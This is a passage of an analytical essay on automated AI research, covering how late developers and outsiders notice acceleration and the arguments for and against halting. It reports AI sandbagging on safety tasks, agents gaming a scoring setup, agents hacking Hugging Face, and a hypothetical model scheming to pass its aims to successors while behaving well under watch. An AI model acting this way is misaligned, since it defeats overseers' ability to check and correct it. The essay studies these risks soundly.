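The seven-month figure comes from Anthropic's reporting schedule. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months, and each report may describe the company as it was up to 30 days before publication. A model that staff began using the day after one report's cut-off might therefore not appear in a report for seven months. Anthropic must report within 30 days if it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed, but this rule shortens the delay only after someone has recognised the risk.

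Benchmark trends add a further delay, because a model's scores reflect research that its developer finished before training it, and it takes several models to distinguish a new trend from one unusually good result. It therefore makes sense for Anthropic's policy to count expected acceleration as well as observed acceleration, although an outside reviewer has less to check in a forecast than in a result.

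Part of this delay is avoidable. Auditors who worked permanently inside a company would not have to start from nothing for each assessment, and AI systems could analyse logs and write tests much faster than people. It is hard to say whether that would be enough at ten times the current pace, since people would still have to interpret ambiguous evidence.

### Whether acceleration would be obvious anyway

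The threshold may be easier to notice than all this suggests. Frontier developers need enormous data centres, hire visibly and sell their models to the public. If AI research became several times faster, customers would see better models arrive more often, and researchers at other organisations would see the benchmark scores. Investors would also demand an explanation for the spending.

Mowshowitz takes roughly this view of 2026. He writes that the pace had obviously doubled and that people inside the companies had been saying so in public. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

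He is right that the general direction was visible. But the size of the acceleration surprised even METR's team, and the published figures showed that progress was fast much more clearly than they showed why.

Spending and staffing are weakest as signals of a software-driven intelligence explosion, the case that worries people most. It might involve no unusual construction or chip purchases, and staff numbers might not fall, because a company could keep its researchers and have them supervise agents. Better models would still reveal the acceleration if the company released them, but outsiders would lose that signal too if it kept them for its own research.

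A change as large as a doubling would therefore probably become visible within months at a company that keeps selling its best models. Outsiders would find it much harder to tell when a particular line was crossed, or whether AI caused the change.

### What a rival state could tell

A rival government has the same public evidence and less reason to believe what the company says about it. An auditor's report redacted to keep useful information from other AI developers wouldn't help it either. But a rival government can use espionage, which auditors can't. Anthropic does not currently commit to stopping a capable state from stealing its models. Its policy recommends that level of protection for the whole industry, and the security standard it maintains explicitly excludes threats from staff whom a foreign state has recruited or coerced. A state with good spies might therefore learn of a breakthrough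 before the developer's own government does.

Stolen information would probably not settle the question. Even METR, with extensive access to Anthropic's data, could give only a rough estimate of the pace. A spy agency with a few documents and an informant would know far less and might mistake ambitious internal targets for results.

A false alarm and a missed threshold could both be dangerous. Chan and colleagues warn that if one state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, its rivals could have a reason to take or threaten pre-emptive action. A government might do so because it wrongly believed a rival's AI research had begun to run away. If it missed a real acceleration, it would have no chance to negotiate before the balance of power shifted. Reliable information would reduce both risks, but a company or state in the lead may not want to share it unless an agreement obliges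 its rivals to do the same.

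## The argument for stopping before the threshold

An AI company may realise that it has reached the threshold only months afterwards, and outsiders may find out later still. People who want development to halt before that point count this delay among their reasons. Their case comes in many versions, and most of them rest on some or all of five premises:

1. Past the threshold, AI capabilities would grow faster than people's ability to oversee them.
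2. Alignment is not reliable enough to last through many generations of models that AI systems build.
3. Crossing the threshold would be hard to reverse.
4. Safety research and public institutions need time, and the loop would take it away.
5. Nobody can locate the threshold exactly, so a stop has to come before it.

The argument for stopping depends most on the claims that alignment is not dependable and that crossing the threshold would be hard to undo. Rapid progress would be much less alarming if alignment were dependable, though people could still misuse the results. If a company could easily undo the step, it could cross the threshold, see what happened and go back.

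### Who wants a halt, and what they would stop

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the most sweeping version of this argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its core claim, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), is that people who build superhuman AI lose control of it by default. The claim covers any group anywhere that builds superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, with "anything remotely like current techniques", as quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die*. On this view, it makes no difference which company or country builds superintelligence first, and automated AI research is dangerous mainly because it is a fast way to get there.

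In *The Direct Institutional Plan*, the campaign group ControlAI asks governments to ban the deliberate development of superintelligence and also to prohibit its "precursors", including automated AI research. The group's longer plan, *A Narrow Path*, aims to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years.

Scientists have signed shorter statements. In one from Beijing, which Field and colleagues quote, participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety declared that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. This is weaker than a halt, because it would allow even full RSI if people approved every step as a formality. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a statement whose signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support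 and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. It did not set a separate limit on automated research.

The institute's president, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, called self-improvement without humans "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity" in an Associated Press story published by Fortune, *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026).

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, wants companies to stop at once, even if their competitors carry on. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) argues that anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay or avoid it, unconditionally. The same post quotes Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who also considers full recursive self-improvement dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company, but who wants to slow down on the way there rather than stop.

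Toby Ord would restrict RSI for reasons that don't require an intelligence explosion. Ord lists four:

- RSI would probably speed up the work that creates risks more than the work that reduces them, such as safety research, deliberation inside the company and society's efforts to respond.
- A single misaligned AI could deliberately corrupt every AI that came after it.
- Bigger jumps between models would leave society no chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful AI does.
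- A wider gap between the leading AI and a rival a few months behind would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

In a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord said that RSI probably would not cause an explosion. He thought AI able to take over the world or double the pace of science was more likely to arrive around 2038 than in the next few years. He still favoured a moratorium on superintelligence. He preferred "moratorium" to "pause" because development resumes automatically after a pause, whereas people have to make a case for ending a moratorium. He did not know exactly where the limit should be.

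### Oversight that falls behind

Once agents do most of the research, capabilities can advance faster than oversight. A program can score a new training method overnight, but a person judging whether the resulting model is safe must read, ask questions and wait for further tests. In 17 of Field and colleagues' 25 interviews, researchers feared that AI development would outpace people's ability to understand or control it.

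The danger arises if AI speeds up capabilities research more than it speeds up oversight. Suppose it makes capabilities research five times as fast and oversight twice as fast. After a year, the company has made five years' worth of progress in capabilities but only two years' worth in oversight. Without the speed-up, it would have had five years to work on oversight before reaching the same capabilities, so it is three years less prepared. If both had become five times as fast, the company would not have this gap, although courts and parliaments would still be working at their old pace.

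Control engineers distinguish open-loop systems, which carry out a plan without using the results to change it, from closed-loop systems, which observe the results and adjust. If an AI model improves only when people retrain it, someone has an opportunity to object to each improvement. A model that improves itself, or trains the next one, closes the loop and removes that opportunity. But closed loops are common in ordinary technology, from chemical plants to heating systems, and they cause little trouble because engineers limit how far the system may adjust itself. The distinction explains why a person in the loop matters, but a rule against closed loops would be very bad unless it applied only to those that produce more capable AI.

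John Thickstun, a Cornell computer scientist whom Fortune also quotes, is more sceptical than Aguirre. He says people have used each generation of models to help write code for the next for years, and that attempts to have models train and improve new AI systems have brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps. If progress continues this way, oversight has time to adapt. One researcher in Field and colleagues' study also expected gradual, observable change, and objected to the idea that recursive self-improvement is absent until somebody gets it working.

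The review bottleneck at Anthropic supports part of this objection, because Claude's code had to wait for people to review it. Oversight falls behind only if a company stops waiting, either by reviewing less or by handing the review to another AI system whose judgement people then have to trust. Companies have strong commercial reasons to do one or the other, so the premise is plausible as a prediction about what companies will choose, but not as a consequence of the technology.

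Ord argues that even gradual RSI can be too fast. He agrees that it is safer than a program rewriting itself in secret, because people can stay involved, correct mistakes and monitor the systems. But a temporary acceleration that produced five years of progress in one year would be enough for safety work to fall behind, even if progress levelled off afterwards.

### Flaws that pass from one model to the next

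Today people train each new model, and they can start again if something goes wrong. Past the threshold, a model would choose the training data, write the tests and interpret the results for its successor. A mistake in one generation could then affect the next, and a model with aims of its own could deliberately pass them on. In Ord's example, a future GPT-8 that was scheming against its developer while designing GPT-9 could preserve its objectives in the new model, and so compromise the whole line of models.

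If alignment can fail at each handover, the risk of losing it grows with the number of generations. Suppose each handover has a 95 per cent chance of producing a successor as well aligned as the model before it, and nobody repairs failures. The chance that alignment survives is then 74 per cent after six handovers and 36 per cent after twenty. If each handover were 99 per cent reliable, it would be 94 per cent after six and 82 per cent after twenty.

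The argument depends heavily on the assumption that nobody repairs a failure. If half of all misaligned models were followed by an aligned one, because people or other AI systems noticed the problem and fixed it, the chance of being in a misaligned generation would level off at about 9 per cent. Accidental flaws might get fixed, since they leave evidence and no one is hiding them. A model that concealed its aims would be much harder to correct, and a single misaligned generation might do irreparable damage if it were capable enough.

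Researchers disagree about how likely such a failure is, and some have become much less worried. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left a job in AI safety because he saw no point in more speculative work on alignment. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports both changes of mind but argues that some of the biggest problems are far from solved and that more are coming.

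Yudkowsky and Soares have also drawn criticism for their certainty. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that a book titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* should be full of evidence for its main claim, but is not. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a post by someone who considers an AI takeover plausible, rejects Yudkowsky's view that it is more than 98 per cent likely.

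These criticisms weaken the claim that disaster is nearly certain. They do less to weaken the case for a halt, which doesn't require a probability of disaster anywhere near 98 per cent. Someone who accepts Dalrymple's lower figure still thinks there is at least a one in twenty chance of extinction, and few people would board an aeroplane with that chance of crashing. Dalrymple's estimate is also for AI in general, so we can't infer from it how well alignment would hold up over a long series of models that people had not trained.

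### AI systems that do the alignment work

The same automation might make each generation safer as well as more capable. This hope is not new. Situational Awareness' *IIIc. Superalignment*, by a former member of OpenAI's alignment staff, accepted that current techniques would not work on superhuman systems but expressed optimism that researchers would muddle through. According to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Resources for Chapter 11*, Yudkowsky and Soares use the chapter "An Alchemy, Not a Science" to discuss whether people could simply direct AI to solve the alignment problem. There is now some evidence on whether automation can improve safety.

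Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked AI agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour that researchers can already measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (harmful requests in disguise). Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and trained a small model with it for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks, and the agents shared their results before trying again. A method scored zero unless it improved every benchmark, which made it harder to succeed by exploiting a quirk of a single test.

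The agents made progress on all ten failures. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each spent up to eight hours on an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours of searching on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while each winning method was the best of roughly 150. But an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so a laboratory could afford many attempts.

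In another experiment in the paper, closer to the situation past the threshold, Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve the alignment of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 per cent on a simulated audit of its behaviour. The released version, which had received all of Anthropic's alignment training, scored 72 per cent. A weaker model can therefore do a good deal to align a stronger one. However, the two models were only two points apart on Epoch AI's capabilities index, and Anthropic had already given the early version some alignment training. If a fast loop brought larger jumps in capability, each model would have to align a successor much more capable than itself.

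The agents could also work only on what a test measured. Chen, Wen and Kirchner warn that some failures have no benchmark, because they are new or were too rare in weaker models for anyone to write one. Other failures may appear only when a model works on something for days, and then an agent could no longer try hundreds of ideas at half an hour each. Alignment might keep improving but fall behind capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

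In much of safety research, no score shows whether an idea is good, so someone has to judge. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can do this. They asked experienced researchers to rate AI-written proposals for safety research, discuss their disagreements in pairs and then revise their ratings. They kept 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers were confident and had rated one proposal clearly higher. Claude Fable 5, the best of the models, picked the higher-rated proposal 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and an estimated 77 per cent for another human researcher. Most models were close to chance, including some that are among the best at other work.

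With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten points in either direction, so Fable 5 may not be better than guessing. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's version of *TASTE* estimated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought that neither they nor the model had been given enough to form a considered opinion. The human standard is also unreliable, because the researchers agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time before they talked. If experts can barely agree on which safety research is promising, it will be hard to train a model to recognise it, and hard to tell whether the training has worked.

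Capabilities research also includes both work that a program can score and work that needs judgement, but the split is more serious for alignment. A bad idea for improving alignment can produce a model that passes every test and misbehaves later, whereas a bad idea for improving capabilities usually produces a model that is noticeably weak. A model might also work less hard on safety than on other things. SnipVote's *GPT-6 Astra sabotages AI safety efforts* (2026) summarises an OpenAI report in which GPT-6 Astra completed 40 per cent fewer tasks when they looked like safety research.

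Chen, Wen and Kirchner's results can even support a halt. Their agents ran on existing models, so a company could stop building more capable ones and keep using the current ones for alignment research. The reply that AI will solve alignment counts against a halt only if solving it takes models more capable than today's. That may be true of the parts that nobody can measure, but people would also find it hardest to check a more capable model's answers there.

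### Whether a company could turn back

The idea of a point of no return goes back to early writing on superintelligence. A Norwegian newspaper profile, reprinted in part in Häggström's *Porträtterad i Morgenbladet* (2026), describes it as the point when machines start to improve themselves without human help.

Taken literally, this claim is too strong for the capability threshold. An agent that has just become able to build a better successor still runs in a data centre that people control. The company can decline to use it for that purpose, or switch it off. Even if the company goes ahead, the successor may take months to train, and people could intervene before the next one. Häggström allows for this in his own calculation, supposing that Anthropic might lose the ability to stop its AI after six more generations, though he thinks six may well be a gross overestimate.

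Six generations would take a year and a half if each took three months, or about ten months if the first took three months and each later one took a quarter less time than the one before. METR needed twelve weeks, nearly as long as one three-month generation, to estimate how fast Anthropic was progressing.

Each new generation of models would also make it harder for a company to stop, even if the models did not resist. The company's products and share price would come to depend on the faster pace. Its researchers would have spent months supervising work they used to do, and they might no longer understand it well enough to take over. Other developers would know that the approach worked. If someone had stolen a model, the company could delete only its own copy.

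So reversal probably becomes difficult at some point after the threshold, and nobody knows how long after. This makes the premise weaker than its advocates often suggest, because a company might be able to cross the threshold cautiously and stop at the first sign of trouble. It would need to recognise the trouble in time and be willing to give up its lead. If a misaligned model behaved well while it was being watched, the company would see no trouble and have no reason to stop.

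### Time for research and for consent

*Should we pace AI self-improvement*, from the economics newsletter Noahpinion, gives two examples of what people could do with more time: tighten security around biological laboratories and improve alignment. It adds that nobody really knows yet which precautions will be enough. Finding out usually takes some experience of things going wrong. Ord compares AI with cars and guns, which people first encountered in weaker forms and learned to regulate after manageable harm. If a self-improvement loop skipped several years' worth of intermediate models, people would lose the chance to learn from them in the same way.

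One such lesson came in 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing afterwards that a similarly misaligned but more capable group of agents could have caused catastrophic damage. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company designed a new test around the incident and used it on its next major model. It could do that because the agents were not yet capable of worse and because it had time to write the test before the next model came out. The example also counts slightly against a halt, since nobody would have learned the lesson if development had stopped a year earlier.

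Extra time helps only if people use it to prepare, and they could do much of that preparation without a halt. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends steps that governments and companies could take now, including holding the people who control AI development to account, spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries, and building AI tools that help groups make decisions. These tools might also let institutions move faster, which would narrow the gap between AI progress and their ability to respond to it.

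Some delays have little to do with how fast anyone can think. A treaty requires governments to trust one another, and an inspection system requires people to build it and find its faults. Faster AI researchers would not speed up public consent either. Ord argues that companies should not impose enormous risks on strangers without meeting ordinary standards of evidence, and that neither Silicon Valley nor the West should make the decision before most of the world has seriously considered it. He thinks building superintelligence would be extraordinarily hard to justify if less than half of humanity wanted it. The argument from consent would hold even if alignment turned out to be easy, so it depends less on technical forecasts than any other part of the case.

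### Why the stop would have to come early

If everyone knew where the threshold was, the first four premises would support development right up to it. Because its position is uncertain, the argument supports stopping earlier.

Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, with no idea where the edge is. He advises stopping the car, whereas Amodei, as Häggström tells it, proposed slowing to about 50. When Amodei later said how long Anthropic would wait before using a new model for research, Häggström decided that 85 would have been a fairer figure.

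As the image shows, nobody can plan to brake at an edge they can't see. The disagreement with Amodei is over whether slowing down is enough. It is enough if the driver can then see further than the car needs to stop. For AI, the stopping distance is the progress a company makes while people measure, argue and decide. Slower development would shorten that distance, but tests would still have to give warning from further away than that, and at present they don't reliably do so.

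A simple calculation shows how uncertainty about the threshold combines with the loss from crossing it. Suppose continued development is equally likely to reach the threshold at any time between one and three years from now. Each further month of progress brings benefits worth 1 unit, and crossing the threshold unprepared brings a one-off expected loss of *L* units.

If people knew that the threshold was exactly two years away, they would collect 24 months of benefits and stop. Since they don't, each month in the uncertain period, which runs from 12 to 36 months from now, adds 1 unit of benefit and a 1 in 24 chance of the loss *L*, or an average loss of *L*/24. If *L* is more than 24, the average loss exceeds the benefit in every month of that period, so the best time to stop is at its start, a year before the middle estimate. If *L* is less than 24, the calculation gives no reason to stop.

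Crossing the threshold might well turn out fine, and *L* has to reflect that. Suppose a catastrophe would be as bad as losing a thousand years of the benefits, or 12,000 units. If crossing has a 1 per cent chance of leading to catastrophe, *L* is 120, and stopping early is clearly right. If the chance is 0.1 per cent, *L* is 12, and it is better to go on. The break-even point is 0.2 per cent. People who take extinction seriously tend to put the chance far higher than that. Ord notes that even a 1 per cent chance of extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, more than in the Second World War, without counting future generations.

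More uncertainty can call for an earlier stop, but it also makes that stop harder to justify. If the stretch were 48 months long with the same middle, it would begin today, so a stop would have to come immediately. Each month would carry only half the risk, however, so *L* would have to exceed 48 to justify stopping then. But if measurement delays keep a company from knowing where it is until three months later, it has to stop three months sooner.

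The calculation simply assumes that stopping works and that no competitor crosses the threshold instead. It counts the benefits of each month as lost, although a temporary halt would only postpone many of them. It also assumes that people learn nothing about the position of the threshold along the way. If better measurements could narrow the range from 24 months to 6, it might be worth continuing for a while to get them, provided it was safe to do so.

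Several of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed distrusted fixed lines. One said that a line drawn too early could hold back beneficial work, while one drawn too late would be useless when needed. Another expected that AI might pass a threshold such as automated research without much happening, making any line chosen earlier look silly. A third said that the more concrete a line is, the less it has to do with the abstract danger of an intelligence explosion. Five clearly preferred rules on transparency, which would let governments respond to what they saw. But one former employee of a frontier developer described a red line as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", and a rule that leaves the decision until later relies on somebody to notice a problem in time and act on it.

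The same reasoning could also have justified a halt in 2020, when nobody knew exactly where the threshold was but the chance of crossing it in any given month was tiny. A halt then would have prevented a great deal of good for very little safety. Advocates therefore have to say when the dangerous period begins, and they need more than uncertainty about the threshold to do so. By late 2026, some of the most closely followed forecasters expected AI in 2027 that could replace the best human AI researchers, and Anthropic had declared that its own threshold for automated research was met. For anyone who accepts those forecasts, the dangerous period has begun or is about to, and stopping before the threshold means stopping more or less now. Someone who shares Ord's expectation of a much later date could accept all five premises and still think that there are years left to prepare.

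## Arguments against stopping, and the replies

Many people who accept that automated AI research is dangerous still oppose stopping it. Some expect a halt to put worse people in the lead. Others worry about the cures it would delay, the jump in capabilities when it ended, or the power of whoever enforced it. Other opponents of a halt doubt that the research is dangerous.

### Who would lead if the careful stopped

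In June 2026 Anthropic called for developers to set up a way to pause AI development in case AI systems began to improve themselves faster than society could manage. According to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026), Anthropic also warned that if one company slowed down alone while less cautious ones carried on, everyone could be less safe.

Decker (2026) argues in *Three Points About AI Safety* that if the leading developers stopped, the companies behind them would catch up, and expects that all of them would then take more risks. A developer can reduce risk by monitoring its training runs more closely or by waiting whenever something looks wrong, but both are expensive, and it can afford them only if it has a lead over its rivals and some market power.

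The blogger Scott Alexander made the most debated version of this argument in the autumn of 2026. He coined the name SURA (Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness) for the opposing view that companies worried about alignment should stop regardless of what their competitors do, and that their employees should quit. According to the summary in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alexander would prefer a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen, so he wants careful people to be running the leading companies if it doesn't. Those companies would build a lead, pause together just before AI became dangerous, use the lead to make one system safe, and release it just before anyone else caught up.

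In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2026) objects that this amounts to racing. He compares it with openly nationalistic calls for America to win, and finds the same reasoning in both: powerful AI is dangerous, we are the good guys, so we should get there first. He asks what would happen if everyone behaved this way. Any developer can believe it is the careful one, and if they all act on that belief, they produce the race each of them fears. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's reply that a mutual pause was always his first choice and a pause among the most careful companies his second. Alexander accepted that those companies might fail to agree on one.

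The plan also has a practical weakness. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, points out that a company can slow down without falling behind only while its lead lasts, and that the lead may be short if everyone is racing. The forecaster Eli Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026).

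### Halts that depend on what others do

A company can stop racing without giving up for good. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) describes how one frontier developer could announce that it has stopped its largest training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments too. The developer moves the staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them, and asks other companies and governments to join the halt. If they don't, it resumes training. The company can define the halt to suit its own teams, which is much simpler than negotiating a definition with competitors.

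Under this plan the company risks losing some months of progress, but not permanently losing its place in the industry. The hard part is deciding whether the other companies have responded. Irving argues against the idea that a promise to pause if others pause is easier to obtain than a pause, because companies rarely act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals will do. His own plan requires the same kind of judgement when the company decides whether to resume. For instance, a rival might stop its big training runs but keep working on algorithms, and the company would have to decide whether that counted as a response.

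Lifland proposes something similar for countries. The United States would pause AI R&D as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. It would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless. Even then, it would go as slowly as it could without losing and try to slow China down.

Whether such an offer could work depends on whether each side would still want to rush if the other held back. Carlsmith thinks the AI race may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each side does best to cooperate if it expects the other to. People often describe it instead as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by rushing whatever the other does. In Carlsmith's example, the risk of extinction is 50 per cent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if the rival does,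 and 10 per cent if neither rushes.

Suppose your country values a future that it leads at 1, a future that its rival leads at *v*, and a shared future halfway between them. If the rival is rushing, rushing is worth 0.5 and holding back, which lets the rival win, is worth 0.4*v*, so your country should rush. If the rival is holding back, rushing is still worth 0.5, but holding back is worth 0.9 × (1 + *v*)/2, which is more than 0.5 whenever *v* is above about 0.11. Both countries would then hold back if each trusted the other to do the same, unless one of them valued a future led by its rival at less than a ninth of a future it led itself, in which case they would be back in a prisoner's dilemma.

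The risks in this example are invented, and the result changes if a government doesn't believe in them. Carlsmith notes that such a government might rush whatever anyone else did and refuse any agreement. But the example answers the claim that a joint halt is irrational for the countries taking part. The problem is easier within one country because a law can bind all the companies at once, and Carlsmith is more hopeful about such laws than about treaties.

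### The cost of waiting

Amodei expects AI to be able to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his father died of a disease that became curable just a few years later. More people would die if a halt delayed such cures, and advocates of stopping can't dismiss this as a commercial concern.

Stopping would delay only the benefits that require more capable systems, since people could go on using existing models. Carlsmith discusses a 2026 analysis by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which counts only the interests of people now alive and assumes that safe superintelligence would greatly lengthen and improve their lives. On those assumptions, Bostrom finds that a delay of a few years might be worthwhile but a decade or more generally would not. Even if the initial risk of death from superintelligence is 99 per cent, waiting may not be worthwhile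 if it barely reduces that risk, because people would die in the meantime and gain almost nothing.

Waiting another year is therefore justified only if the fall in risk outweighs the harm of waiting. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 per cent. If superintelligence would prevent all those deaths, another year's delay is worth it to people now alive only if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Carlsmith makes a similar calculation for humanity's whole future. He puts the background risk of some other existential catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, at about 0.1 per cent a year, so a delay would have to cut the risk from AI by only about 0.1 percentage points a year to be worthwhile.

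Suppose that each year of delay removes a tenth of whatever risk remains. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, the first year removes 2 points, and for people now alive, waiting stays worthwhile for ten years. If it starts at 5 per cent, the first year removes only half a point, which is too little to justify waiting for their sake. By the standard for humanity's future, though, waiting would still be worthwhile for about 16 years.

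So the two sides can agree on the value of cures but still disagree about a halt, because they differ on how large the risk is, how fast research would reduce it and how much future generations count. Carlsmith thinks a delay of at least a few years would pass the test, since the easiest safety work comes first. But he criticises advocates who would halt development over a risk of 1 per cent or less without asking how fast safety research is progressing, or who would wait for something like a formal proof of safety. The background risk could also rise during a halt, for example if existing AI made biological weapons easier to build.

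A more extreme version of the objection is that a halt might never end. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that recent progress depends on enormous investment, which in turn depends on market sentiment, and that a pause would probably bring on an AI winter, a long period of little funding. Only the slow improvement of computer chips would then drive progress. The post treats never developing superintelligence as worse than even a moderate risk of extinction.

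Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds the fear of a permanent halt hard to understand. If AI is as valuable as its supporters think, people are unlikely to forget about it forever. She compares those who worry about this to a burning man who won't let anyone put out the fire in case he can never get warm again. She thinks the harm from too much regulation is tiny compared with the harm from too little. Her argument answers the fear of a permanent halt well, but it is less convincing for someone aged 70, who might not live through a twenty-year funding drought.

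### Chips and ideas that pile up

During a halt, factories could keep making chips and researchers could keep finding better algorithms. Developers might use all the new chips and algorithms at once when the halt ended. People in the field call this accumulated capacity an overhang.

If compute and algorithmic efficiency each tripled every year, a two-year halt followed by unrestricted training would produce an 81-fold jump in effective training compute. Without the halt, developers would have made the same increase in steps, giving society a chance to adjust to each one. Ord fears RSI partly because it could cause big jumps, so a badly designed halt could bring about part of what it was meant to prevent.

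The problem begins during the halt. Carlsmith warns that algorithmic research is much harder to monitor than compute, so any chips that escape the restrictions can do more as algorithms improve. With algorithms improving threefold a year, a hidden data centre a ninth the size of the largest legal one could, after two years, match what the larger one could do at the start. This may limit how long a halt between countries that distrust each other can last.

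The best reply is to end the halt in stages. Carlsmith would prefer restrictions that continue at each new level of capability, with developers taking the next step only after meeting a safety standard for it. A halt might also slow the accumulation of chips and algorithmic improvements. Without very large training runs, developers would find fewer of those improvements that help mainly at that scale, and they would have less reason to buy chips.

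The objections that a halt would leave a large stock of unused chips and that development would never restart partly undermine each other. If a pause frightened investors away for decades, as wolajacy expects, no large stock of chips would build up. If investors kept paying for chips, the fear that development would never restart looks exaggerated. Algorithms could still improve in either case, since some of that research costs little.

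### Power over the technology

Someone has to enforce a halt, and the enforcer might become dangerous. In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, thedavidsj criticises people who present the choice as one between a serious risk of catastrophe and a trivial delay. Some proposals would put the world's supply of compute under strict control. thedavidsj argues that whoever ran that system would hold great power and might create a permanent authoritarian society.

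Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who co-founded the teaching organisation fast.ai, warned in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that rules made in the name of safety could leave the most powerful technology to those rich enough to train it or unscrupulous enough to steal it. He thought such groups might become more powerful than any state. He wanted governments to support open-source models, which anyone can download and change, so that many more people could take part.

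A dispute in June 2026 gave this argument a concrete target. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, and one page of the 319-page system card described new limits on how well the model would help with frontier AI research, such as building the systems for pretraining. When Anthropic's safeguards against hacking take effect, a weaker model answers instead. Under the new limits, Anthropic would have altered the user's prompt or adjusted the model itself to make its help less effective, without telling the user. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. Its stated reason was that recent models could accelerate their own development.

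The programmer Simon Willison drew attention to the passage on his blog (Willison, 2026). He disliked the idea of a model secretly giving worse answers to slow down research that might conflict with its maker's goals. Anthropic withdrew the policy after widespread anger among researchers. Besides being secret, the policy was one-sided, because Anthropic could still use its best model for its own frontier research.

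Howard (2026) proposed that the laboratory with the best model agree not to use it for frontier research, while everybody else has access to it. He argued that the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing, and that no company could use its lead to increase its power. He didn't want to slow recursive self-improvement himself and would rather open it up as widely as possible, but he argued that a company that has the best model and wants a slowdown should start by restricting itself.

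Howard is right about the power imbalance, but the frontier could still advance under his rule. A rival could use the best model to build a better one. The rival would then have to stop using its new model for research, while everyone else, including the first laboratory, could start using it that way. The companies would take turns advancing the frontier, though perhaps more slowly, because the best-equipped laboratory would sometimes have to rely on weaker tools. Wide access would also do little to address fears of misalignment, since more groups could build a successor that escaped their control.

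Carlsmith supports restraint, but one of his main worries about an international regime is that it could concentrate power. This worry applies mostly to halts that one body enforces on everyone. A company that stops on its own gains no power over others, and domestic regulation uses existing institutions. An unrestrained race could also leave one company or state far ahead of the rest, so the objection doesn't favour carrying on as before.

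### Slowing down instead

Amodei (2026) accepts much of the argument for a halt but rejects its conclusion. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. He still wants companies to slow down at what he calls the most treacherous part of the journey.

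Most of this argument is about whether a halt is desirable. Only the point about authoritarian states suggests that a halt is infeasible, and it concerns a worldwide halt. Amodei's promise to stop if he changed his mind implies that Anthropic could stop.

Amodei also wants Anthropic to stay near the front because it hopes to set an example that other companies will follow, which he calls a race to the top. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon take more interest in the practice. He thinks setting an example works best for the leading company, but admits that it also works to some extent for others and that staying ahead speeds up the whole field.

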